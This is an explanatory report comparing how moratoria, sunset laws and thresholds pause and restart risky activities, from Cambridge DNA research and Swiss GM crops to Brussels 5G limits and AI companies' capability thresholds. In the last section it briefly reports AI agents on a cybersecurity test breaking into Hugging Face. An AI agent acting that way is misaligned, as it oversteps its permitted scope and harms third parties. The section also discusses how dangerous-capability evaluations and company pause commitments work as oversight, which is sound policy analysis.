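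The review body will consist of officials and experts. It must name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, but the policy does not require it to debate cases in public the way the vaccine committee did in 2021. Universities must also set up their own review panels, and the government encourages them to include local residents. Cambridge gave residents a stronger role in 1976, when they wrote the recommendations themselves.

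NIH has consulted more widely on a separate proposal to replace the guidelines that followed Asilomar. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) reports that the agency held six regional listening sessions and invited comments on a draft until 19 October 2026. But the borderline projects do not depend on that proposal, so this consultation does not determine when they restart.

### Why these pauses start suddenly and run late

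| Pause | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge moratorium, 1976 | 3 months | About 7 months |
| Bird flu researchers' pause, 2012 | 60 days | 1 year |
| Federal funding pause, 2014 | Less than 1 year | 3 years and 2 months |
| Federal suspension, 2025 | 120 days to write the policy | Still in force after 16 months |

None of these pauses had a measured trigger, so each began only when the issue attracted enough political attention. The Cambridge pause came after a building plan, a newspaper article and a vote that passed by a majority of one. The 2014 pause followed accidents in laboratories that were doing other work, and the 2025 suspension followed a change of president. Such events can be informative, as the 2014 accidents were about laboratory safety. But a similar danger could go unnoticed for years if no newspaper reported it and no politician took it up.

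A numerical trigger would not easily solve this problem. If the trigger counted people infected by a modified virus, the first case might already be the start of a pandemic. Counting spills and equipment failures would give earlier warning, but laboratories would have a reason to under-report them. For this kind of danger, there is a good case for letting officials act on early evidence, provided they must also finish the review.

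None of the four pauses imposed a penalty for finishing late, and which side a delay hurt depended on whether the pause ended by default. The Cambridge moratorium expired unless the council renewed it, so opponents of the research had to win another vote to gain more time. The federal pauses continued until officials completed a policy, so researchers lost time whenever the officials were slow. Having to judge only one class of experiments in one city probably also helped the Cambridge board finish quickly.

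An open-ended pause could keep some of that pressure if a missed deadline had a consequence. For example, when the 120-day deadline passed in 2025, an interim panel could have begun reviewing the suspended projects one by one. Researchers with a strong safety case could then have resumed work before the full policy was finished, while dangerous work stayed frozen.

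## Laws with an expiry date: Swiss gene technology, facial recognition and US surveillance

Like the Cambridge moratorium, a law with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless legislators renew it. If they do nothing, an activity the law banned can resume, and one that depended on the law's permission must stop.

Switzerland set an expiry date for its ban on growing genetically modified (GM) crops, as did California for its ban on facial recognition in police body cameras and the US Congress for its authorisation of a large surveillance programme. New York's ban on facial recognition in schools also had a date, but could not end without a public study. None of these laws had an indicator or a threshold.

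### Switzerland's five-year ban, now in its third decade

In November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on the commercial growing of GM crops. The government and parliament had recommended a no vote, according to Times Higher Education (2005). They argued that existing law was safe enough and that a ban could harm Swiss research. One argument from supporters was that farmers could use the time to improve their organic methods and marketing.

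Researchers could still gather evidence under the moratorium. It does not apply to field trials or to the sale of GM food and animal feed (Federal biosafety committee (EFBS), *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*). The government also commissioned a national research programme, NRP 59, on the benefits and risks of GM plants. In July 2009 it proposed extending the ban by three years to allow time for scientific work (Swiss Federal Council, *GMO-free agriculture*, 2009).

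In 2012, NRP 59 reported no evidence that the GM crops then in commercial use harmed health or the environment because of their genetic modification. It also concluded that they would bring Swiss farmers only modest economic benefits. Parliament kept the ban and has now extended it five times.

| Extended until | Circumstances |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | The government wanted time for research |
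| End of 2017 | NRP 59 had reported no added risk |
| End of 2021 | Parliament rejected special zones for GM crops |
| End of 2025 | Parliament asked for rules on new breeding techniques |
| End of 2030 | The new rules were not ready |

The moratorium had no provision for ending it if the research findings were favourable. The research could show whether the crops were dangerous, but many supporters of the ban had other concerns, such as whether farmers could still sell their produce as GM-free and who would pay if a neighbour's GM pollen contaminated a field. According to the campaign group GMWatch's *Switzerland extends its GMO moratorium, explicitly covering gene-edited GM plants* (2021), the 2021 extension came with a demand for a report on coexistence and liability.

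Opponents of the ban argue that the safety reason for it no longer holds. They can also point out that parliament rejected one solution to the coexistence problem, a cabinet proposal to confine GM crops to certain areas after 2021, according to Swissinfo's *Parliament backs extension of GMO moratorium*. This complaint is fair, because an unresolved coexistence problem can justify repeated extensions. But toxicity studies could not settle whether voters wanted GM farming, and NRP 59 had not found that allowing it would bring large benefits.

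Parliament had to act to extend the ban each time, because it would otherwise have expired. The lower house backed the latest extension by 153 votes to 42 in March 2025, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025). The upper house passed it that June with no votes against, according to Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the Moratorium on Genetic Engineering* (2025). Because the majorities were so large, the default of expiry made little difference to the outcome.

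The current dispute is about genome editing, which alters a plant's own DNA, often without adding genes from another species. The Free Democrats and Green-Liberals wanted to exempt it from the moratorium in 2021, but the lower house refused, according to VLOG, a German association for GM-free food. Parliament then told the government to propose a risk-based way of authorising new techniques. Exemptions would go only to plants that offer added value over conventional ones for farmers, consumers and the environment (Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament paves way for genome editing*), so proof of safety alone would not be enough.

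In September 2024 the government announced a separate law on the new techniques and planned to send parliament a bill in early 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years*. Opponents launched a popular initiative for strict rules the same month (AgbioInvestor, *Swiss GMO Moratorium to be Extended*, 2024). A parliamentary committee had supported extending the moratorium by two years, but parliament extended it by five. In 2026 the moratorium still covers genome-edited crops, so farmers may not grow them commercially.

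### California's ban on facial recognition in body cameras

California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras took effect at the start of 2020 and expired on 1 January 2023. *California Law Prohibits Facial Recognition on Police Body Cameras* (Police Magazine, 2019) reports that Phil Ting, the assembly member who wrote the law, first proposed a permanent ban, and that it was unclear whether any police force in the state used the technology this way.

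In May 2022 the state Senate voted on a bill to make the ban permanent. LegiScan's *CA SB1038* (2022) records 19 votes in favour, 9 against and 12 senators not voting. The bill failed because it needed 21 votes, a majority of all 40 senators. Not voting therefore had the same effect as voting no, which helped the technology's supporters because the ban was due to expire. If a permission to use the technology had been due to expire instead, the 12 senators who did not vote would have helped to stop its use.

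A second bill, in 2023, would have restored the ban for ten years, but a committee cut this to three years. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023) reports that more than 50 civil rights and social justice groups supported the bill and over 20 law enforcement organisations opposed it. The analysis also cites a 2020 dissertation in which facial recognition had error rates of up to 100 per cent when the person wearing the camera was moving. ACLU of Northern California's *Pass the Freedom from Face Surveillance Act (AB 1034)* lists the bill as inactive.

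The ban had not required anyone to study the technology while it was in force, and the lack of research was apparent at a hearing in March 2023. A former police sergeant on the committee asked how often facial recognition had helped police catch violent criminals or find missing people. The bill's co-sponsor replied that nobody had come to testify about that, Government Technology reported. Several members thought the state should improve or restrict the technology instead of banning it. Ting said that, with the ban gone, "we actually have no safeguards". He no longer believed a ban or moratorium could pass, and proposed limits on police use instead.

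### New York's ban in schools

The Lockport school district in western New York switched on a $1.4 million facial recognition system in January 2020, according to Time. Its 300 cameras checked people entering school buildings against a list of those barred from the property. Parents sued the state for approving the system, and the legislature responded by banning schools from buying or using almost any biometric technology, including fingerprint readers.

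Under the law, as set out in New York State Senate's *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools*, the ban would last until 1 July 2022 or until the state education commissioner authorised the technology, whichever came later. The commissioner could not authorise it until the state's technology office had published a report on twelve topics, including false matches, data breaches, cost and whether the systems improve security. The office had to seek the views of teachers, parents and experts through public hearings and other means.

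The report, published on 7 August 2023, drew on more than 1,000 survey responses from parents, school staff, police and others. School personnel were "overwhelmingly against" the technology, according to StateScoop's *NY school personnel 'overwhelmingly against' biometric tech*. The report concluded that the risks of facial recognition in schools might outweigh the benefits, though safety could justify using it on visitors (Foss (2023), *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings*). An industry representative told Foss that the report relied on outdated research and that higher error rates for some groups were "mostly a solved problem".

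On 27 September 2023 New York State's education commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned schools from using facial recognition "unless and until" a later order allowed it. She wrote in the order that there was little information about real cases in which the technology had helped to prevent violence (New York State Education Department, 2023). Even if the industry was right about error rates, that would not have shown that the technology had a benefit. The order let individual schools decide whether to use fingerprint readers and other biometric tools, but they must consider privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. The Security Industry Association, a trade group for security companies, could therefore report the same decision as the end of a ban, in *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023).

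California's ban ended automatically on a set date. New York's ban could not end before its set date, and lifting it also required a report and a decision. The New York report was 13 months late, so under California's rule, schools could have installed the cameras before officials finished it.

New York's rule also had a drawback: it stopped schools from using fingerprint readers for nearly three years, and the commissioner then found that fingerprint identification raised minimal concerns. A law that banned only facial recognition during the study would have avoided most of this disruption. The rule also put little pressure on officials to finish the study, the same weakness that prolonged the federal pauses in pathogen research.

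The 2023 order has no expiry date and does not specify what evidence would change it. The commissioner could lift it with another order, and the report that the law requires already exists. New York State Senate bill *S. 9643*, introduced in March 2026, would permanently ban most biometric technology in schools, with an exception for fingerprint logins on devices. It would also remove the requirements for a report and hearings and the commissioner's power to end the ban, so only the legislature could change it.

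### Section 702, a permission that lapses

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the messages and calls of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target communicates with an American, the agencies collect the American's side too, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search for it later without a warrant. Most of the political argument is about these searches.

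Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008 and has set a new expiry date at each renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

| Renewed in | New expiry date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | None |
| December 2017 | 19 January 2018 | None |
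| January 2018 | End of 2023 | First rules on searches for Americans' data |
| December 2023 | 19 April 2024 | None |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Stricter rules on FBI searches, wider collection powers |
| 17 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | None |
| 30 April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | None |

As the deadline of 20 April 2026 approached, Republican rebels in the House of Representatives defeated a five-year extension and an 18-month one. Congress then extended the deadline by ten days (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026). On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal that required an FBI attorney's approval, but not a warrant, to search for Americans' data. The bill had no chance in the Senate because it also banned a government digital currency. With hours left, Congress agreed on a second stopgap, which the House passed by 261 votes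 to 111 (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026).

On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill, and section 702 expired a week later. The surveillance continued because a special court approves the programme's procedures for up to a year at a time, and the law keeps an existing approval in force after the section expires. The court gave its latest approval in March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day (KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026)). In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a newsletter citing The Intercept.

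This grace period keeps a dispute in Congress from suddenly cutting off intelligence, but it also puts the real deadline nine months after the one in the statute. After March the government would generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The administration might look for an alternative. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes a letter in which two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

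In early December 2026 Congress had still not renewed the section. Senator Mark Warner, a supporter, said a renewal could pass this year only if it was attached to a larger bill. According to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, more than two dozen advocacy groups objected in a November letter that putting it in the annual defence bill or other must-pass legislation would bypass open debate. The deadline has given reformers bargaining power because they can stop the programme by withholding their votes, but if the renewal becomes part of the defence bill, they would have to vote against the whole bill to do so.

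### Real review or routine renewal

Legal scholars disagree about whether expiry dates improve legislation. Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that they suit newly recognised risks, because legislators can act early and decide again once they know more. Rebecca Kysar, writing about temporary tax breaks in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), warned that expiry dates give lobbyists a reason to return with money before every deadline.

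In 1976 the US state of Colorado gave many of its agencies expiry dates, and most other states passed similar laws within a few years. Several later suspended or repealed them, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system. There, a commission made up mainly of legislators studies each agency and holds public hearings before its expiry date. Most agencies survive, usually with changes, but Texas has abolished several dozen since 1977.

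Congress has renewed section 702 seven times but substantially changed the rules only twice. Four of the other five renewals were stopgaps of a few weeks or months that Congress passed to give itself more time. The fifth, in 2012, extended the section for five years without changes and is the only clear case of routine approval. The Congressional Research Service observes that debate intensifies as each expiry date approaches and that Congress has usually amended the section through renewals. Congress might have amended a permanent law too, but without a deadline its leaders could have avoided the vote.

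Lawmakers can also expand a power when they review it. In 2024 Congress required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or attorney before most searches for Americans' data, but it also required more types of companies to cooperate and added drug trafficking to the permitted subjects of surveillance.

How well legislators can review an expiring law depends on what they are allowed to know about its use. The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an article by critics of the programme in Homeland Security News Wire, reports that a secret court ruling criticised the government for using filters to find Americans' messages without recording this as a search. If so, the official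 counts are too low, the fall since 2022 may not show that tighter rules worked, and Congress has been debating renewal without a reliable measure of the practice it disagrees about most.

An expiry date seems to force a vote effectively but do little to produce evidence to inform it. Texas and New York required a study first, and each got one. California did not require one, and its legislators were still asking basic questions after the ban had ended. However, a study does not decide the outcome, as NRP 59 showed in Switzerland. Most of the evidence on expiry dates comes from individual cases, with few comparisons between similar laws with and without them.

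### When a date works better than a threshold

An expiry date is useful when the harm is hard to count. A threshold based on wrongful arrests would miss the people who stayed away from a protest because an officer's camera might identify them. Nobody can record how many did so, but people can at least raise the problem at a hearing before the law expires. An expiry date also works when the only people able to measure something would rather not report it, as with secret surveillance, because the permission expires whether or not the agency counts its searches honestly.

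Expiry dates also suit questions that research can answer on a predictable schedule. The Swiss government could reasonably expect results from a programme lasting several years. But if a technology might cause rapid, measurable harm, waiting for the expiry date is dangerous. In a vaccine trial with no safety review until its permission expired, many people could be injured before the review.

A law can combine an expiry date with a threshold. A state could permit facial recognition in body cameras for three years, require an independent study six months before that permission expires, and suspend use earlier if an agreed number of false matches led to arrests. The threshold would cover reported errors, and the police would have to justify the use again after three years even if the threshold was never reached.

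## The Brussels radiation limit and the citizens' committee on 5G

In Brussels, a fixed limit on radiation from phone masts, with no expiry date, delayed 5G mobile networks until the regional parliament raised the limit in 2023. Before the government drafted the increase, 45 residents chosen by lot spent five weeks discussing 5G with 15 members of the parliament.

### Why 6 volts per metre left no room for 5G

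The limit restricts how strong radio waves from antennas can be in places open to the public. Engineers express this strength as an electric field, in volts per metre (V/m), or as the power passing through a square metre, in watts. Power rises with the square of the field, so doubling the field quadruples the power.

The region set its first limit in 2007 as a precaution and relaxed it in 2014 to 6 V/m at a frequency of 900 megahertz (MHz). The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), whose guideline the World Health Organization recommends, allows 41.2 V/m at that frequency, or about 47 times as much power. The guideline also includes a safety margin, since tissue heating, the only effect researchers have established, begins at about 292 V/m.

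What mattered for 5G was that the limit covered all the antennas affecting a spot together. Belgium's constitutional court, the Cour constitutionnelle (2024), in *Arrêt n° 132/2024*, quotes the old rule. Each frequency had its own maximum power, and the shares of those maximums could not add up to more than 1:

S₁/L₁ + S₂/L₂ + … ≤ 1

where S is the power measured at a frequency and L the maximum for it. Suppose a balcony receives 0.048 watts per square metre at 900 MHz, where the maximum was 0.096, and 0.077 at 1,800 MHz, where it was 0.192. Those signals use 50 and 40 per cent of the allowance. A new 5G antenna at 3,500 MHz, where the maximum was 0.22, adds 0.044, or another 20 per cent. The total is now 110 per cent and breaks the rule, although the 5G signal is at only a fifth of its own maximum.

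Older networks had already used most of the allowance. The Mobile & Wireless Forum (2019), an industry association, complained that the last increase had provided only the minimum that 4G needed. The federal telecoms regulator concluded that the limit had to change if Brussels wanted 5G and expected data traffic to grow, according to BIPT's *Have the radiation standards been adjusted*. Operators could have switched off older networks, which would have cut off older phones, or used many more weak antennas, which would have raised costs and annoyed neighbours. An environmental assessment later found that operators could have run 5G antennas under the limit, though the regulator's conclusion suggests that they could not have offered much of a service.

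In 2019 the regional environment minister, Céline Fremault, halted a planned 5G pilot. The government had agreed with three operators to relax the limit, but the region could not estimate the radiation from the new antennas, and a pilot was not feasible under the limit still in force. *Due to Health Concerns, Brussels Stops 5G Installation* (Frank, 2019) quotes Fremault, from the local press, as saying that residents were "not guinea pigs whose health I can sell at a profit". The pilot stopped because nobody could show in advance that it would comply, not because any measurement had exceeded 6 V/m.

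Besides the radiation limit, another obstacle to 5G was a dispute among Belgian politicians over how to divide the proceeds of the licences. The federal regulator issued provisional licences in 2020, and opponents also challenged those in court, according to The Brussels Times' *5G rollout*.

### How the committee worked

The Brussels parliament changed its rules in December 2019 to allow "deliberative committees" of elected members and residents drawn by lot. In *Les commissions délibératives entre parlementaires et citoyens tirés au sort* (2021), Vrydagh, Bottin and colleagues call this a world first. Some of them had advised on the design.

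Politicians chose the first topic. Fremault's party, by then in opposition, proposed 5G, and the six governing parties followed with their own proposal. Parliament approved the governing parties' proposal on 12 February 2021, with 47 votes in favour and 36 abstentions. Parliament had wanted to start with a topic suggested by residents, and 1,431 people had signed a proposal to house homeless people in empty buildings. But the government would soon have to write rules for 5G, and parliament wanted to hear from residents first.

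The committee considered how 5G should be introduced in Brussels, given its effects on the environment, health, the economy, jobs and technology, but not whether it should be introduced at all. CIRB's *Brussels residents invited to have their say on 5G* (2021) reports that the committee's chair, Tristan Roberti of the French-speaking green party Ecolo, pointed out that Belgian regions do not make that decision.

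Parliament posted invitations to 10,000 people aged 16 or over, drawn from the national register. Foreigners were eligible, although they cannot vote in regional elections. About 1,100 people signed up, and a second draw selected 45 of them to match the population by sex, age, district, language, education and employment. The organisers made sure to include people without an internet connection, offered childcare and let participants bring a carer.

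Before the discussions, the residents received briefing sheets written by experts and by people with a direct interest in 5G. Two specialists joined the steering committee to check that the material was balanced and covered the main arguments. The programme ran from 29 April to 5 June 2021 and had an introductory meeting, a day of expert presentations and first discussions, two days of deliberation, a day for drafting and voting, and a morning to present the results. The small-group discussions were private so that people could speak freely.

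The residents voted first on each recommendation, by secret ballot. Their vote was advisory because the Belgian constitution reserves public power for the bodies it names. The politicians then voted in public, and their vote decided whether the committee adopted the recommendation. If most residents supported a recommendation and most politicians opposed it or abstained, or the reverse, the politicians had to explain why. The relevant parliamentary committee then had six months to respond to the report, giving reasons for what it accepted and rejected.

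The committee adopted 43 recommendations, according to *Brussels inches towards easing 5G radiation rules* (2021). The most important was to raise the limit enough for 5G. The committee also called for public monitoring of the health effects of radiation, a single system of municipal antenna taxes, and a study of possible 5G-free zones, which would let researchers compare areas with and without 5G (The Brussels Times' *Brussels’ citizen committee brings city one step closer to 5G rollout*). Such zones would make a weak experiment, because their residents would still travel through the rest of the city. But the monitoring could have added a measure of harm to a limit based only on exposure.

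### From the vote to 5G service

In July 2021, about seven weeks after the committee finished, the regional government agreed to raise the limit to about 14.5 V/m. It had other reasons besides the committee's advice. Telecompaper's *Brussels region approves increase in RF limits to allow for 5G roll-out* (2021) mentions the regulator's warning that 4G networks could become congested, and Computable reports that the decision also drew on the work of a separate 5G coordination platform.

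The draft law went through an environmental assessment and a public inquiry. The ordinance, dated 2 March 2023, set a lower limit indoors than outdoors.

| Limit at 900 MHz | Field (V/m) | Power compared with the ICNIRP guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels, 2014 to 2023 | 6 | 2.1% |
| Brussels indoors, from 2023 | 9.19 | 5% |
| Brussels outdoors, from 2023 | 14.57 | 12.5% |
| Flanders | 20.6 | 25% |
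| ICNIRP guideline | 41.2 | 100% |

The balcony that was at 110 per cent of the old allowance would be at about 19 per cent of the new outdoor one. The total now includes radio and television signals, which the old limit excluded.

Alain Maron, who succeeded Fremault as environment minister, said the draft put the committee's essential recommendations into effect (The Brussels Times' *Brussels government approves increase in 5G radiation standards*). This is clearly true of the higher limit. The ordinance also requires operators to reduce waste and energy use, but the constitutional court's account of it doesn't mention 5G-free zones or a new system of health monitoring.

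Two associations and three residents who said radio waves made them ill asked the court to annul the increase. They argued that Belgium's health council had recommended stricter limits and that the government's motives were mainly economic. They said the limit had risen more than twentyfold, which fits a comparison with the original 2007 limit. The new limit allowed 5.9 times as much power outdoors as the 2014 limit, and 2.3 times as much indoors.

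The court rejected the challenge on 21 November 2024. The constitution forbids a significant reduction in environmental protection without reasonable justification, and the judges accepted the demand for 5G as sufficient justification. They also relied on the environmental assessment, according to which a higher limit slightly raised the risk of effects not yet demonstrated, but that risk was very low.

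The opponents also argued that 5G could not guarantee compliance at every moment and in every public place, as the ordinance requires. A similar problem had stopped the pilot in 2019. The court did not answer this argument, saying it had no power to decide whether a law can work in practice.

Operators could switch on 5G from September 2023 once they had permits, which took between 30 days and eight weeks (Mobile Europe's *Brussels will finally get 5G from September*). Covering the whole city would take up to another year because even the new limit required extra antennas on existing sites (Cenerva's *5G expected to be available in Brussels from September*). In late 2024, tests by the benchmarking company MedUX still placed Brussels behind other European cities (Advanced Television's *Brussels falling behind in European 5G services*, 2025). The late start and the strict limit may both have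 contributed, but a ranking cannot separate their effects. BIPT still lists the region's limit as about 14.5 V/m.

### How much influence the residents had

About 11 per cent of the people invited signed up, and 4 per cent of those got a place. The second draw could correct for differences in age or education, but none of the published criteria covered opinions about 5G or interest in politics. People who distrusted the exercise may have stayed away. According to Symbioses, Mathieu Weemaels, a resident who took part, first wondered whether the exercise was only meant to ease politicians' consciences, and an organiser phoned to explain it.

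Simon and Vrydagh (2023), in *Fusing representative and deliberative democracy*, studied the first five committees through observation and 14 interviews. They found that politicians knew more about the issues than the residents did and were more used to debating, and that some had a disproportionate influence. In the final votes, the politicians followed their party lines and argued at length over wording. Simon and Vrydagh could not tell how far the recommendations were the residents' own ideas. Their evidence is also limited, because they list eight members of parliament but no residents among their interviewees.

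The organisers had tried to prevent this with small groups, trained facilitators and three residents for each politician. Victor (2022), in *Les commissions délibératives bruxelloises*, found unequal speaking time in a later committee on another subject, but participants there approved of the ratio of residents to politicians. Democracy Technologies suggests giving residents time to talk among themselves before the politicians join them.

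There is also a good argument for including politicians. Sophie Devillers, a researcher who worked on the project, said that their presence creates a "transmission belt" between the residents' discussions and parliament, CIRB reports. Recommendations from citizens' panels often come to nothing because no politician feels responsible for them. In Brussels, members of the committee that handles environmental law had helped to write the recommendations. Simon and Vrydagh's interviewees also said that the meetings helped residents understand how hard it is to pass a law, and none called the committees a failure.

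It is unclear whether the discussions changed anyone's mind about 5G, because no survey of the same residents before and after appears to have been published. The party-line votes suggest that the politicians, at least, did not change their views much.

Critics in politics and the media accused Ecolo of using the committee to avoid responsibility for 5G, which was unpopular with its voters. The direction of policy was largely set before the residents met. An earlier government had already agreed to relax the limit, the regulator had recommended it, and the question put to the committee presupposed that 5G would arrive. But an opposition party had first proposed the topic, and an increase had failed in the previous term, so the committee may have made the increase politically possible. The sequence of events fits both the description supporters would give, that the committee lent the increase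 legitimacy, and the one critics would give, that it provided political cover. The residents probably had more influence over the conditions attached to 5G than over whether the limit would rise.

*Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the European Union's citizens' panels on virtual worlds and AI.

### A standing limit and an optional debate

The Brussels limit had an indicator and a threshold, but it was not a freeze trigger, because no radiation reading caused the halt. Operators and officials could see beforehand that a full 5G network would exceed 6 V/m, so the limit prevented the rollout from starting.

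The limit also had no restart rule specifying what evidence or discussion would justify raising it, and parliament could have done so without consulting residents. 5G went ahead because parliament raised the threshold, while the estimated radiation from a 5G network stayed as high as before. Ending a halt this way would be troubling if the indicator were a count of injuries. It is easier to defend here because the limit is a precaution against harm that nobody has demonstrated. The number mostly reflects how cautious the region wants to be, and a rule that required proof of complete safety might never allow a restart.

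A deliberation requirement would have made the debate compulsory instead of leaving it up to politicians. The ordinance could, for example, have required a panel of residents drawn by lot to meet before any change to the limit, with a deadline and a question that allowed them to leave it unchanged. The residents could then have drafted the recommendations themselves, as the Cambridge review board did in 1977.

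One part of the 2023 ordinance does come close to a trigger. Operators must be able to prove at any time that they comply, and must act immediately if they learn that radiation has exceeded the limit. The ordinance also suspends the limit in an emergency. Phone networks in Brussels were overloaded for hours after the terrorist attacks of March 2016, and a parliamentary inquiry recommended letting operators raise their power at once in a crisis. The constitutional court found that this exemption significantly reduced protection, but accepted it because it applies only to isolated emergencies.

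## Capability thresholds at AI companies

Several AI companies have set limits for themselves, whereas the Brussels parliament imposed its radiation limit on phone companies. The companies usually write these limits as if-then commitments. If a model has a specified ability, the company pauses work until specified safeguards are in place. The indicator is the model's performance on tests of a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The capability threshold is the level at which the company requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

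This form lets a company keep working while its models are too weak to need the safeguards. It also includes a restart rule, because work resumes once the safeguards exist. But if nobody knows how to build them, the halt could last for years, and investors and competition would put the company under great pressure to reinterpret its promise.

### From one company's promise to a shared pause

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, promoted such rules in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic published the first one that month. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December with the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or below after safeguards, and to develop it further only if the risk was "high" or below. The top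 level was "critical". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would define themselves.

A halt at one company does little if a competitor builds the same thing a few months later. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a five-step scheme to address this problem. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. The other developers receive a warning and pause their own related work. Researchers then analyse the capability and put precautions in place. Each developer resumes only after reaching set safety thresholds.

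The scheme could rely on public pressure alone, an agreement between developers, an auditor they all hire, or legal requirements. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that an agreement might break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from jointly holding back products.

A developer that would have to halt alone has a reason to test less rigorously, because it would fall behind its rivals. That incentive is weaker if the rivals must halt too. But they would be halting because of a test that they did not run and might not be allowed to inspect, and some might be years away from building a model with the same ability.

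### What Anthropic has promised about pausing

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay releases whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could follow the safety procedures they required. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

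The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, kept the pause but put other steps before it. If a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave similar assurance. If those were not good enough, it would withdraw the model, and it would pause the training of equally capable models until its security was adequate. A footnote let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor passed the threshold without equivalent safeguards.

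The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause even if others did not. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and turned many planned safeguards into public goals that the company would report on. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

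Kaplan's argument is a reasonable objection to stopping alone, and the same reasoning led Alaga and Schuett to propose a shared pause. But the new condition is much easier to escape than the old one. No company can see its competitors' unreleased models, so leaders who do not want to stop can always doubt that they are ahead.

### What OpenAI had committed to before Astra

By 2026 OpenAI was working under the second version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical needs them even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

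OpenAI's policy classifies a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. The policy then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, so restarting depends on a document that OpenAI itself writes.

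Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold is partly a matter of judgement. Staff choose "indicative thresholds" for automated tests in advance, but a Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with all the other evidence. The company's leadership appoints the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying its advice. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse.

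A test score alone would not have been enough to assess Astra, a model that OpenAI was developing in the summer of 2026. Astra scored 100 per cent on one benchmark of offensive skill, so that benchmark could no longer measure the model's capability. OpenAI was also concerned that the benchmark's material had appeared in Astra's training data. Staff therefore built a test from 20 newer flaws, and experts assessed the model directly.

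### What stopped, and for how long

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's model Astra was not involved. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026) that OpenAI had rated every earlier model High or lower.

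| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access; paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Still held back its largest planned training run and many Astra tasks |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
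| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical level; still held back some small experimental runs |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions |

Fortune (2026) called the two-week pause OpenAI's first pause in development over safety, but it followed the break-in, so it cannot be attributed to the capability threshold alone. The measure most clearly tied to the threshold is the halt on 7 August to Astra work that did not meet the new rules. That halt had no single end date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes moving tasks one by one into more secure environments, starting with safety research.

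OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra, although the policy's phrase "halt further development" seems to require it. In OpenAI's defence, the policy required a halt only until the company had specified a standard, and the company was introducing stricter controls at the same time and continued only the work that met them. A critic could reply that a company that writes the standard as the halt begins can make the halt as short as it likes. OpenAI had also said in the 2025 policy that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the policy on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

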